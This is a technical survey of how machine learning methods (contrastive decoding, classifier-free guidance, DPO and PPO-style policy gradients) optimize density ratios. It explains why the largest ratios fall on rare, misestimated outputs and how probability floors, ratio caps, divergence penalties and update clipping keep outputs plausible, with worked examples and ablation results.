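# Plausibility constraints against the exploitation of density ratios

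## Density ratios and the four settings that optimize them

Many machine learning methods score an output by its density ratio, which is how many times more probable the output is under one distribution than under another. They use this score to select outputs or to train a model. Such methods are used to generate text with language models, to generate images, to train models on human preferences, and in reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding what it does well. Optimizing a density ratio too strongly tends to favor rare or broken outputs, so each method includes a plausibility constraint, a rule that restricts the optimizer to plausible outputs.

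### A ratio of two probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and make up the model's next-token distribution. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

*f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2010) defines a density ratio as the ratio of two probability densities. For tokens, the ratio uses probabilities instead of densities. Its logarithm, the log ratio, is positive where the numerator is larger and negative where the denominator is larger. Log ratios are convenient because they can be summed over the tokens in a passage.

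Suppose that a vocabulary holds only three words, and that a large and a small model both complete "The capital of Australia is":

| Next token | Large model | Small model | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Sydney and Melbourne get the same ratio, although both models make Sydney three times as probable as Melbourne. Dividing removes information about an output's absolute probability (0.000003 over 0.000001 is also 3), which causes most of the problems with density ratios.

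A gentler option than picking the output with the highest ratio is to multiply a distribution by the ratio raised to some power w, then rescale the result to sum to one. This gives a tilted distribution. In the example, tilting the large model with w = 1 raises the probability of Canberra from 0.60 to 0.90, and tilting it with w = 2 raises it to 0.98.

### The four settings

The formulas below leave out the prompt, on which every probability depends.

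| Setting | Formula | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x) | large model, fixed | small model, fixed |
| Classifier-free guidance | (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z) | model with label c, fixed | model without label, fixed |
| Direct preference optimization | −log σ( β log [π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] ) | policy in training | reference, fixed |
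| Importance-weighted policy gradients | average of [π(y)/π_old(y)]·A(y) | policy in training | policy at sampling time |

Contrastive decoding generates text from language models without further training. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposed it because the two usual methods work badly for open-ended text: searching for the most probable continuation gives short, repetitive text, and random sampling drifts off the subject. Both faults are worse in small models than in large ones, so the method compares a large model, the expert, with a small one, the amateur, and looks for tokens x on which the expert's log probability exceeds the amateur's by the most. In one of the paper's pairs, the expert has 13 billion parameters and the amateur has 125 million.

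Classifier-free guidance is used in diffusion models, which generate images and other continuous data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise ε in the noisy image z, and this prediction is a negative multiple of the gradient of the log probability of z. Guidance is meant to make the image fit its label or caption c more strongly. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) train one network to predict the noise both with and without the label. When sampling, they start from the unlabeled prediction and extrapolate past the labeled one, and w sets how far past. The samples are cleaner and more typical but less diverse.

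The formula for guidance is written with gradients, so the density ratio does not appear in it directly. The ratio is p(z given c) divided by p(z), or how much more probable the label makes the image. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance as replacing the conditional distribution at each noise level with a version tilted by this ratio. This description is useful but not exact for the finished images. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that guided sampling breaks the link between data and noise on which diffusion theory rests, and earlier work suggests that it only weakly approximates the tilted distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues write the guidance strength as γ, which equals 1 + w in Ho and Salimans's notation, so "no guidance" means γ = 1 or w = 0.

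Guidance also works on text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies it to a language model's next-token scores and needs no separate unconditional model, because dropping the prompt from the same model's input gives the unconditional scores. This is very close to contrastive decoding. Li and colleagues list, as a special case of their method, using one model as both expert and amateur and giving the amateur less of the context.

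Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on human judgments that response y₊ is better than response y₋. The older method fits a separate reward model to such judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. A policy is a model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs, and the reference is the distribution it should stay near, which in DPO is usually the model before preference training. For the policy that solves the penalized problem exactly, the reward equals β times the log ratio between policy and reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the strength of the penalty. DPO therefore trains on the pairs directly, with the loss −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is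 the log ratio for y₊ minus the log ratio for y₋, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as Δ grows.

Importance-weighted policy gradients allow samples to be reused. In reinforcement learning, a policy produces outputs, each output gets an advantage A (how much better it did than expected), and training makes the good ones more probable. After one update, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this on average. In the Australian example, the small model produces Canberra 20 percent of the time, and multiplying those cases by their ratio of 3 recovers the large model's 60 percent. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built the widely used method PPO on this weighted objective. Language-model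 training now commonly uses PPO's relatives. According to Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, this training typically makes a few updates, such as four, on each batch of samples. With only one update per batch, the two policies are the same and the ratio is always 1.

### A score to raise, or a distance traveled

In contrastive decoding and in guidance, both models are fixed, so the density ratio of every output is determined before the search begins. Both methods use this ratio as the score and search for outputs where it is high.

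DPO and importance-weighted policy gradients put the policy in training in the numerator. At the start, the policy normally equals the distribution in the denominator, so every ratio is 1. A later ratio of 5 means that training has made that output five times as probable as it was. A preference label or a reward drives the optimizer, and the ratio measures how far the policy has moved in response. This distinction is somewhat less clear in DPO, because its log ratio also serves as the reward and its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log ratios grows.

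The settings also differ in which side of the ratio is trusted, which affects the choice of constraint. In contrastive decoding, the trusted distribution is the expert, which is the numerator. An output can have a high ratio and still be very improbable under the expert. Bounding the ratio would not prevent this, so a constraint has to check the expert's probability separately. In the two trained settings, the trusted distribution is the denominator, so a large ratio is itself a warning sign. A bound on the ratio can therefore serve as a plausibility constraint in training. For example, if no ratio may exceed 4, an output with a reference probability of one in a million can never rise above four in a million.

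The two trained settings differ in how long they keep the same denominator. DPO keeps its reference fixed for the whole run. In PPO, Schulman and colleagues replace the old policy with the new one after every round of updates, so the ratio measures only the change since the last batch. If each of fifty rounds raises an output's probability by 10 percent, the probability grows more than a hundredfold, even though no single ratio exceeds 1.1.

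### KL and chi-squared divergence

A density ratio describes a single output, so to measure how far apart two whole distributions are, we average some function of the ratio. Two such averages recur in this literature. Here P is the policy, Q is the reference, and r is the ratio P/Q.

The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log ratio over outputs drawn from the policy:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P·log r

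In the example, with the large model as P and the small one as Q, this comes to 0.6 × 1.10 − 0.3 × 0.69 − 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.38. The order matters, because averaging log(Q/P) over the small model's outputs gives 0.33. Schulman and colleagues use the reversed order in their version of the penalty, averaging over the old policy, while Rafailov and colleagues average over the policy in training.

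The chi-squared divergence averages the squared distance of the ratio from 1, this time over outputs drawn from the reference:

χ²(P, Q) = Σ Q·(r − 1)²

This sum is the variance of the ratio under the reference, because the ratio's mean there is Σ Q·(P/Q) = Σ P = 1 and (r − 1)² is its squared deviation from that mean. In the example, the variance is 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1. Expanding the square also shows that the average ratio over outputs drawn from the policy is 1 + χ², which is 2 here. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) put a factor of one half in front of the sum, so their divergence for this pair would be 0.5 and the average ratio is 1 + 2χ² in their notation. They use this average ratio to measure coverage, which is how well data drawn from the reference represent the outputs a policy would choose.

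The link between variance and coverage is well known in importance sampling, the statistical technique behind the last row of the third and fourth columns. *Recursive Adaptive Importance Sampling with Optimal Replenishment* (2025) states that minimizing the variance of the weights is equivalent to minimizing the chi-squared divergence. According to *Importance Sampling* (2015), the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows in proportion to the chi-squared divergence, but exponentially with the KL divergence. By that paper's measure of effective sample size, a thousand draws from the small model in the example are equivalent to about five hundred from the large one.

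The choice of divergence hardly matters when the distributions are close, but it matters when a policy moves a little probability to outputs that the reference almost never produces. If a policy gives 1 percent of its probability to an output that the reference produces once in a million draws, and otherwise copies the reference, the density ratio for that output is 10,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than a quarter of the figure for the two models above, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. A thousand samples from the reference would almost certainly not include that output. Huang and colleagues note that a small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence, but not the reverse.

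### Four kinds of constraint

A probability floor removes outputs whose probability under a trusted model is below a threshold. A ratio cap limits how many times more probable any output can become than it is under the reference. A divergence penalty lowers the objective as the average distance between the policy and the reference grows. An update clip stops a sample from contributing to the gradient once its probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time.

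PPO's update clip removes the incentive to move a token's ratio beyond a set interval, say from 0.8 to 1.2. People often mistake it for a cap on the ratio, but the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that it limits neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. Updates driven by other samples can still push a token's ratio outside that interval. The clip also looks only at the sampled token, whose ratio *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a noisy, single-sample estimate of how far the policy has moved. Some methods do cap the ratio, but only as a weight: *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) truncates large importance ratios so that no sample dominates the gradient. This bounds each sample's influence but not how far the policy can move.

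### On-distribution outputs and optimization pressure

All four constraints aim to keep outputs on-distribution. An output is on-distribution if the trusted distribution produces outputs like it often enough that the score there rests on data and not on extrapolation. The words "like it" are needed because any long text is improbable. Two hundred tokens with a probability of 0.3 each make a passage with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰⁵, and the passage may be perfectly ordinary. Asking whether the probability is above zero does not help either, since, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, observes, a standard language model gives every finite sequence some positive probability. (The similar term "on-policy" means something else, namely that the samples come from the current policy.)

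Staying on-distribution and staying close to the reference are different aims, but a divergence penalty doesn't distinguish between them. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly by saying that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested whether the two aims coincide by modeling the reward model's reliable region directly. Its method avoided over-optimization at large KL distances, while policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty over-optimized at smaller ones.

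Optimization pressure is how hard a method pushes its objective. It increases with a larger guidance scale w, a weaker penalty β, a longer training run, or a larger pool of candidates to pick the best from. These settings have no common unit, so researchers often measure the pressure by the KL divergence from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat this divergence as a budget K, within which a policy maximizes an imperfect proxy for the true reward. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy still rises while the true reward falls.

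The methods differ widely on this measure. Picking the best of n candidates shifts the output distribution by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from earlier work. This is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 4.5 for 256. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that PPO produces a much larger shift. The measure is rough, however. Wahi points out that a small shift can concentrate probability on a flaw in the score close to the starting model, while a large shift may pass only through regions where the score is accurate.

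## Why the largest ratios fall on rare outputs

Since no probability exceeds 1, a density ratio of 1,000 requires a denominator of 0.001 or less. The numerator can be as high as 0.9 or as low as one in a billion, and a large space of outputs contains far more implausible candidates than plausible ones.

### The 1/t bound

Let p be the distribution in the numerator and q the one in the denominator. Averaged over outputs drawn from q, the ratio comes to

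Σ q(x)·p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) ≤ 1

where both sums run over the outputs that q can produce. The average is exactly 1 unless p also produces outputs that q never does.

Now take all the outputs whose ratio is at least t. For each of them, q(x) ≤ p(x)/t. Adding up these inequalities gives

q(ratio ≥ t) ≤ p(ratio ≥ t)/t ≤ 1/t

This is a case of Markov's inequality, on which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) bases its tests. Statisticians use the ratio as evidence for p and against q, and *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) calls this result the universal bound. If q is true, a ratio of 20 or more occurs at most 5 percent of the time.

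The bound covers all the high-ratio outputs together, however many there are. If q is the reference in preference training, ten thousand samples from it will contain, on average, at most ten outputs that the policy has made at least a thousand times more probable, so any judgment of those outputs rests on very little data.

This limit does not hold for outputs drawn from p. Deriving it from Markov's inequality requires an average ratio of at most 1, and under p the average is 1 + χ², which can be arbitrarily large. In *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) make the same point about hypothesis tests, where a likelihood ratio has this guarantee only under the distribution for which its average has been established.

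A ratio of 1,000 could belong to an output with p = 0.5 and q = 0.0005, or to one with p = 0.0001 and q = 0.0000001. Contrastive decoding is meant to find outputs of the first kind. A floor on q cannot separate the two. Requiring q to be at least 0.001 limits the ratio to 1,000 but excludes both outputs. The floor has to be on p when p is the trusted distribution.

### A four-output example

In the table below, p and q assign nearly the same probability to every output except D, which is very improbable under both. The last two columns show p reweighted by the ratio raised to the power w.

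| Output | p | q | Ratio p/q | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 44.2% | 0.4% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 38.7% | 0.7% |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.0999999 | 1.0 | 8.6% | 0.1% |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 8.6% | 98.8% |

A search for the highest ratio returns D, which p produces once in ten thousand draws. Tilting is less extreme, but it still gives D about 9 percent of the probability at w = 1 and nearly all of it at w = 2.

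The rare output D again accounts for only about 2 percent of the KL divergence, which is 0.03, but for 61 percent of the chi-squared divergence, which is 0.16.

A floor that discards every output with p below 0.001 removes D, and B then wins with a ratio of 1.5. Clipping the score does not help, because D still beats B if all ratios above 4 count as 4. The token "Net-Message" is a real example of an output like D in contrastive decoding.

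Outputs like D can rank first because their ratio really is the largest, or because an error in one of the models inflates it. Strong tilting magnifies the effect in both cases.

### The ratio can be correct

The largest ratios can fall on rare outputs even when the ratio is computed without estimation error. Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with p centered at 1 and q at 0. The log ratio at a point x is x − 0.5. The ratio is about 1.6 at the center of p and 90 at x = 5, although p puts only about 0.003% of its probability beyond that point. Because the ratio has no maximum, a search that maximizes it keeps moving toward larger x, where both distributions have almost no probability.

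More data or a larger model would not change this, because the ratio is already right. The objective is wrong because it rewards outputs for being relatively more probable under p and ignores their absolute probability.

One possible repair is to divide p by the average of p and q, as *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) does. This relative ratio never exceeds 2, even as two bell curves move apart and the plain ratio grows very large. It helps a great deal with tilting, reducing D's share at w = 2 in the four-output example from 98.8 percent to 0.04 percent. But it doesn't change the result of a search, because the relative ratio rises whenever the plain ratio does. Both rank the outputs in the same order, so D still comes first.

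### Errors in the tail

The ratio is often wrong. Suppose that q's true probability for D is 0.00001, which would make the true ratio 10, but the trained model assigns D a probability of 0.0000001. The model's log probability is then too low by 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms), which multiplies the ratio by e^4.6, or about 100, and raises it to 1,000.

Training hardly corrects such an error, because the output occurs so rarely that the error adds only about 0.00004 nats to the model's average loss. An error of the same absolute size on B, whose q is 0.20, would change the ratio by about 0.005 percent. In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) list this as a known weakness of methods that estimate the two distributions separately and then divide, because small errors in a near-zero denominator become large errors in the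 ratio.

Language models do make errors of this kind, but the errors are hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem by building an artificial language whose true probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million real sentences and treated its output as the language to learn. They then trained new models on a million samples from it. The new models gave too little probability to well-formed sequences, especially the rarest ones, and too much to ill-formed sequences, which the researchers made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. Training on 30 million samples reduced the error, but the improvement then leveled off.

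These models are tiny by current standards, but the underlying difficulty shrinks only slowly with scale because a larger sample of text also contains more words that occur just once. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies this with word frequencies that follow a power law. With an exponent of 1.5, the total probability of words seen exactly once is inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving that probability takes eight times as much data.

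Errors that both models share cancel out in the ratio. If p and q both overestimate the probability of a garbled sentence tenfold, the ratio is unchanged. Only errors that differ between the models distort it.

Even two copies of the same model can assign different probabilities to the same token. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the text and another computes the gradients. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when both run the same weights but round their arithmetic differently. Without rounding differences, every ratio between their probabilities would be 1. If rounding shifts each of the model's raw scores by at most ε, the log probability of a token with probability p can be off by up to about 2ε(1 − p). This limit is about a hundred times smaller for a token with a probability of 0.99 than for a very rare one.

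Li, Xu and colleagues also found that the errors on sampled rare tokens are biased. The generating program is more likely to pick a rare token when rounding has raised its probability, so the tokens that appear tend to have overestimated probabilities, and the errors add up over a long text. Their remedy is a probability floor, which removes tokens less than about 2.3 millionths as probable as the most probable one. The error limit only weakly supports such a low floor, because it is almost the same for a token with a probability of one in a hundred as for one with a probability of one in a billion. It mainly separates near-certain tokens from the rest.

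### The optimizer's curse

Sampling favors overestimated outputs, and taking a maximum favors them much more. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Let c be the chosen option and b the option with the highest true value. The estimate for c is at least as high as the estimate for b, since otherwise b would have been chosen. The true value of c is at most that of b. The overestimate of c (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as the overestimate of b. Since the overestimate of b averages zero, the overestimate of c averages at least zero.

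The overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose that all options are equally good and that their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the original paper's results for this case. The option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when there are three options and 1.54 when there are ten. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about 4.2. If the errors in the log ratio had a standard deviation of one nat, the highest estimated ratio would be too high by a factor of more than 60.

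Those figures assume that all the errors are equally large, but errors in density ratios are larger for rare outputs. If ten common outputs have log ratios with an error of 0.1 nats, ten rare ones have an error of 2 nats, and every true log ratio is zero, the output with the largest estimated ratio will come from the rare group more than 99 times in 100. The rare outputs are no better than the common ones, but their estimates vary more.

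The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in a correction that replaced some faulty simulation results in their paper. Contrastive decoding can therefore work well where the large model has learned something the small one has not, and fail where their predictions differ only by noise.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is. For a log ratio, this would mean pulling it toward zero wherever the models had little data. A probability floor is a crude version of this that discards the estimate when the probability is below a threshold and uses it unchanged otherwise. The floor is much easier to apply because it doesn't require knowing how large the errors are.

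### Strong tilting

The logarithm of a tilted probability is log p + w·log(p/q), minus a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If log q is too low by 4.6 nats, a factor of 100 in q, the sum is therefore too high by 4.6w. At w = 2, an output whose probability should have been multiplied by 100 before normalization is multiplied by a million.

The next table gives D's share of the tilted distribution with its true ratio of 10, from the example above, and with the misestimated ratio of 1,000.

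| w | D's share, ratio 10 | D's share, ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.09% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 6.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 79% | over 99.9% |

At w = 2, the estimation error alone determines whether the rare outputs stay rare or dominate the samples. With the correct ratio, they also come to dominate, but at a larger w. An output with ratio r becomes about as likely as ordinary outputs at roughly w = log(1/p)/log r, which is 1.3 for a ratio of 1,000 and 4 for a ratio of 10. As w grows further, tilting increasingly favors the outputs with the largest ratios. A test at one guidance scale therefore gives little assurance about a scale twice as large.

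### Distributions that barely overlap

The errors described so far affect single outputs. When p and q overlap little, the ratio becomes hard to estimate almost everywhere. A separate field, density-ratio estimation, studies this problem, usually in cases where researchers have samples from p and q but cannot compute either one.

The standard method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, because the ratio can be calculated from an ideal classifier's confidence. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that this gives poor estimates when the distributions are too different, and called this the density-chasm problem. The classifier can then label almost every sample correctly even if its estimate of the ratio is poor. The loss on a sample from p is log(1 + 1/r), where r is the estimated ratio. It is 0.001 for a ratio of a thousand and 0.000001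 for a ratio of a million, so training does almost nothing to correct an estimate that confuses the two.

To rule out a more complicated cause, Rhodes and colleagues estimated the density ratio between a very narrow and a very broad bell curve, using a classifier with a single parameter whose best value gives exactly the right ratio. With 10,000 samples, the fitted value was still far off, and reducing the error by a constant amount took exponentially more samples. In their experiments, the problem began at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The large and small models in the Australian example differ by 0.38 nats on one token, so about fifty such tokens add up to 20 nats.

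McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that mutual information can be certified from samples only up to a limit that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that a lower bound on the KL divergence that holds with high confidence for any pair of distributions cannot exceed log n, where n is the number of samples. Certifying a divergence of 20 nats would therefore take almost 500 million samples.

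How much this matters depends on how the error is measured. In *Bounds on Lp Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, Kitazawa (2024) derived lower bounds on the error for a broad class of smooth estimators. The bound on the root-mean-square error grows like e^(KL/2), so every two extra nats of KL divergence multiply it by about 2.7. The bound on the average absolute error has no such exponential term. In experiments with divergences between 1 and 14 nats, the average error likewise rose mildly, while measures that give more weight to large errors rose steeply. A maximizer is especially vulnerable to large errors because it acts on the single largest estimate, so a ratio model that looks accurate on average may still be useless for search.

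Rhodes and colleagues proposed building a chain of intermediate distributions between p and q, estimating the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiplying the results. This works much better than a single classifier, and later methods have refined it. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses one classifier with several classes, and *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the chain with a continuous path and a way of integrating along it that takes less computation. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* and point out that every step contributes its own error, and these errors compound.

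It is less clear whether the chain helps on new inputs. Each link learns from samples near its own part of the path, but the final ratio is computed by evaluating every link at the same point. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch and saw no harm from it in their experiments. Amalanshu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They prove that, whatever the training method, the average log ratio of p and q over outputs from a third distribution is highly uncertain whenever that distribution is far from p and q. Even with p and q known exactly, N samples can narrow the range of possible values by at most about 2 log N. If the third distribution's KL divergences from p and q add up to 100 nats, a thousand samples still leave a range of at least 86 nats. These are worst-case results for methods that assume nothing about the distributions, and real networks may do better.

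The setup that Amalanshu and colleagues study applies well to optimization, because a strongly guided sampler or a trained policy also produces outputs from a third distribution. Stronger optimization moves this distribution further from both models, where less can be known about the ratio. They reduced the error on their benchmarks by adding samples from the third distribution to the training data. For a policy in training, this would mean collecting new data from the policy.

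Ratios vary more as outputs get longer. Chen and colleagues show that if the n tokens in an output are independent, the average squared ratio over outputs from q is (1 + χ²)ⁿ. With the four-output example at every position, that is about 4 million after 100 tokens, although the KL divergence is only 3 nats. Importance weights have the same variance. Chen and colleagues also warn against mistaking missing data for noise. Where q has no samples, truncating large ratios makes the estimate look stable, but it is still extrapolation. A language model gives every token some positive probability, so its ratios are always defined, and their values don't indicate where data is missing.

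### Warning signs

The most direct check is to look at both probabilities of the winning output, not only their ratio. If both are tiny compared with those of ordinary outputs, as with D, the ratio is unreliable. For text, this check works best on individual tokens, since any long passage has a tiny probability. One token with a far lower probability than its neighbors can account for most of a passage's score.

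Another sign of exploitation is that the score keeps rising while a third model's perplexity jumps. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is higher for text that the model considers less probable. The third model should not be part of the ratio, and should preferably have different training data, or it may share the same errors. A modest rise in perplexity can be harmless, since good writing is not the most predictable writing. A sudden jump suggests that the outputs no longer resemble ordinary text. Low perplexity does not prove quality, because repetitive text also has low perplexity.

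It is also suspicious if a few outputs account for most of the total score. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, propose measuring this by drawing samples from q, dividing the largest ratio by the sum of all the ratios, and averaging the result over repeated draws. They suggest trusting the sample only if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. They prefer this measure to the estimated variance, which can be misleadingly small just because the sample contains none of the outputs with large ratios.

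Chatterjee and Diaconis's measure can miss the same outputs. In their counterexample, a single rare point holds half of the target's probability, and the measure looks fine until the sample includes that point. The measure would miss D in the same way, because a thousand draws from q have only a one in ten thousand chance of containing it. The samples should therefore include outputs that the optimizer has found.

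Poor overlap can be detected before optimization begins. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting histograms of the log ratio for the distributions being compared. If the histograms barely overlap, the distributions share little support and their ratios are unreliable. Overlapping histograms are weaker evidence that the ratios are reliable, because p and q in the four-output example would easily pass this test.

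## Setting the probability cutoff in contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding ranks tokens by how much more probable a large model (the expert) makes them than a small one (the amateur). Since the largest ratios tend to belong to implausible tokens, Li and colleagues added a probability floor, the adaptive plausibility constraint. It has one parameter, α, between 0 and 1. Later variants have kept the floor, often with the original α of 0.1. Researchers debate how much of contrastive decoding's success comes from the floor alone.

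### The method step by step

Subtracting the log probabilities of a more generic model predates contrastive decoding. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that chatbots tend to give safe replies such as "I don't know" whatever the message. They proposed maximizing the mutual information between message and reply. The weighted form of this objective scores a reply by log p(reply given message) − λ·log p(reply).

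This objective had its own safeguards. According to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), the weight λ controls how much to penalize generic replies, and the penalty applies only at test time, so λ can be changed without retraining. In the version that *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes, the score also includes a length term and applies to a list of candidates from beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable. Gibberish therefore rarely gets onto the list.

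Contrastive decoding applies its safeguard to every token instead:

1. Both models compute a probability for every possible next token. In the full method, the amateur sees only the last token of the prompt, which makes it more likely to drift off the subject.
2. The decoder multiplies the expert's highest probability by α and discards every token whose expert probability is below the result.
3. Each remaining token scores log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x).
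4. Beam search adds up these scores along each partial text, keeps the five texts with the highest totals, and moves on to the next token.

With α = 0, every token passes. With α = 1, only the expert's most probable token does, and the amateur has no influence.

In the four-output example from the previous section, the threshold at α = 0.1 would be 0.06. B would still win, although the expert gives A twice the probability. The threshold only determines which tokens are eligible and doesn't give the expert's ranking more weight among those that pass.

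### Two tokens that the ratio misjudges

Li and colleagues show why the cutoff is needed with a biographical passage in which "1961" is a correct next token. The expert model assigns "1961" a probability of 0.1. It assigns "Net-Message" a probability of only 3 × 10⁻⁹, but the amateur model assigns it even less, 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 40,000 and its log is 10.6, the highest in the vocabulary, so a search without the cutoff would choose "Net-Message".

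The ratio can also undervalue a token that is obviously right. For example, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log ratio is only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations.

At α = 0.1, the threshold corrects both errors. "Net-Message" can never pass. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the most probable token must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so the threshold is always at least 2 in a million, almost 700 times the probability of "Net-Message". "1961" always passes, because a tenth of the highest probability cannot exceed 0.1. After "unic", the threshold is 0.099, and all the tokens other than "orn" have a combined probability of only about 0.01. Only "orn" passes, so its poor score no longer matters.

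More generally, a token is certain to be the only one that passes the cutoff when the expert gives it a probability above 1/(1 + α), or 91 percent at α = 0.1. The contrast has no effect on these easy decisions but can still change the choice when the expert is less certain. A fixed probability floor would work less well, because one low enough to leave a choice of names after "She was called" would also admit bad tokens after "unic".

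### Removing the cutoff

Li and colleagues tested the rule by removing it from their method on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, and diversity measures how rarely the text repeats itself.

| | MAUVE | Diversity | Coherence with prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cutoff | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 17.8 |
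| Without cutoff | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 200,000 |

The perplexity comes from a different model, GPT-2 medium. A model that gave all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a perplexity of 50,000, so the text generated without the cutoff has about a quarter of the probability per token that it would have under a uniform guess. The perfect diversity score is misleading, because a stream of unrelated rare tokens never repeats itself.

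These results date from 2022, and MAUVE is a rough measure. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which chooses among the five or six most probable tokens and penalizes similarity to the preceding text. Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score in all three domains, but human graders preferred contrastive search in 65 to 69 percent of pairs. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in MAUVE, but hardly a reason to distrust a fall as large as the one from 0.92 to 0.01.

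The test was also severe because, for GPT-2, Li and colleagues set the amateur's temperature to 0.5. Temperature divides a model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value of 0.5 doubles them. The ranking then follows log p_expert − 2·log p_amateur, which favors tokens that are rare under the amateur even more than the plain ratio does.

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a milder contrast and newer models in *PromptCD*. They ran each model with two prompts, one encouraging a behavior and one discouraging it, and subtracted 0.5 times the log probabilities under the discouraging prompt. In their ablation, they gave models questions with a document that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and counted how often the output contained either the document's answer or the learned one. An output with neither was probably irrelevant or garbled.

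| Model | Contrast without cutoff | Contrast with cutoff | Ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.7% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.8% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

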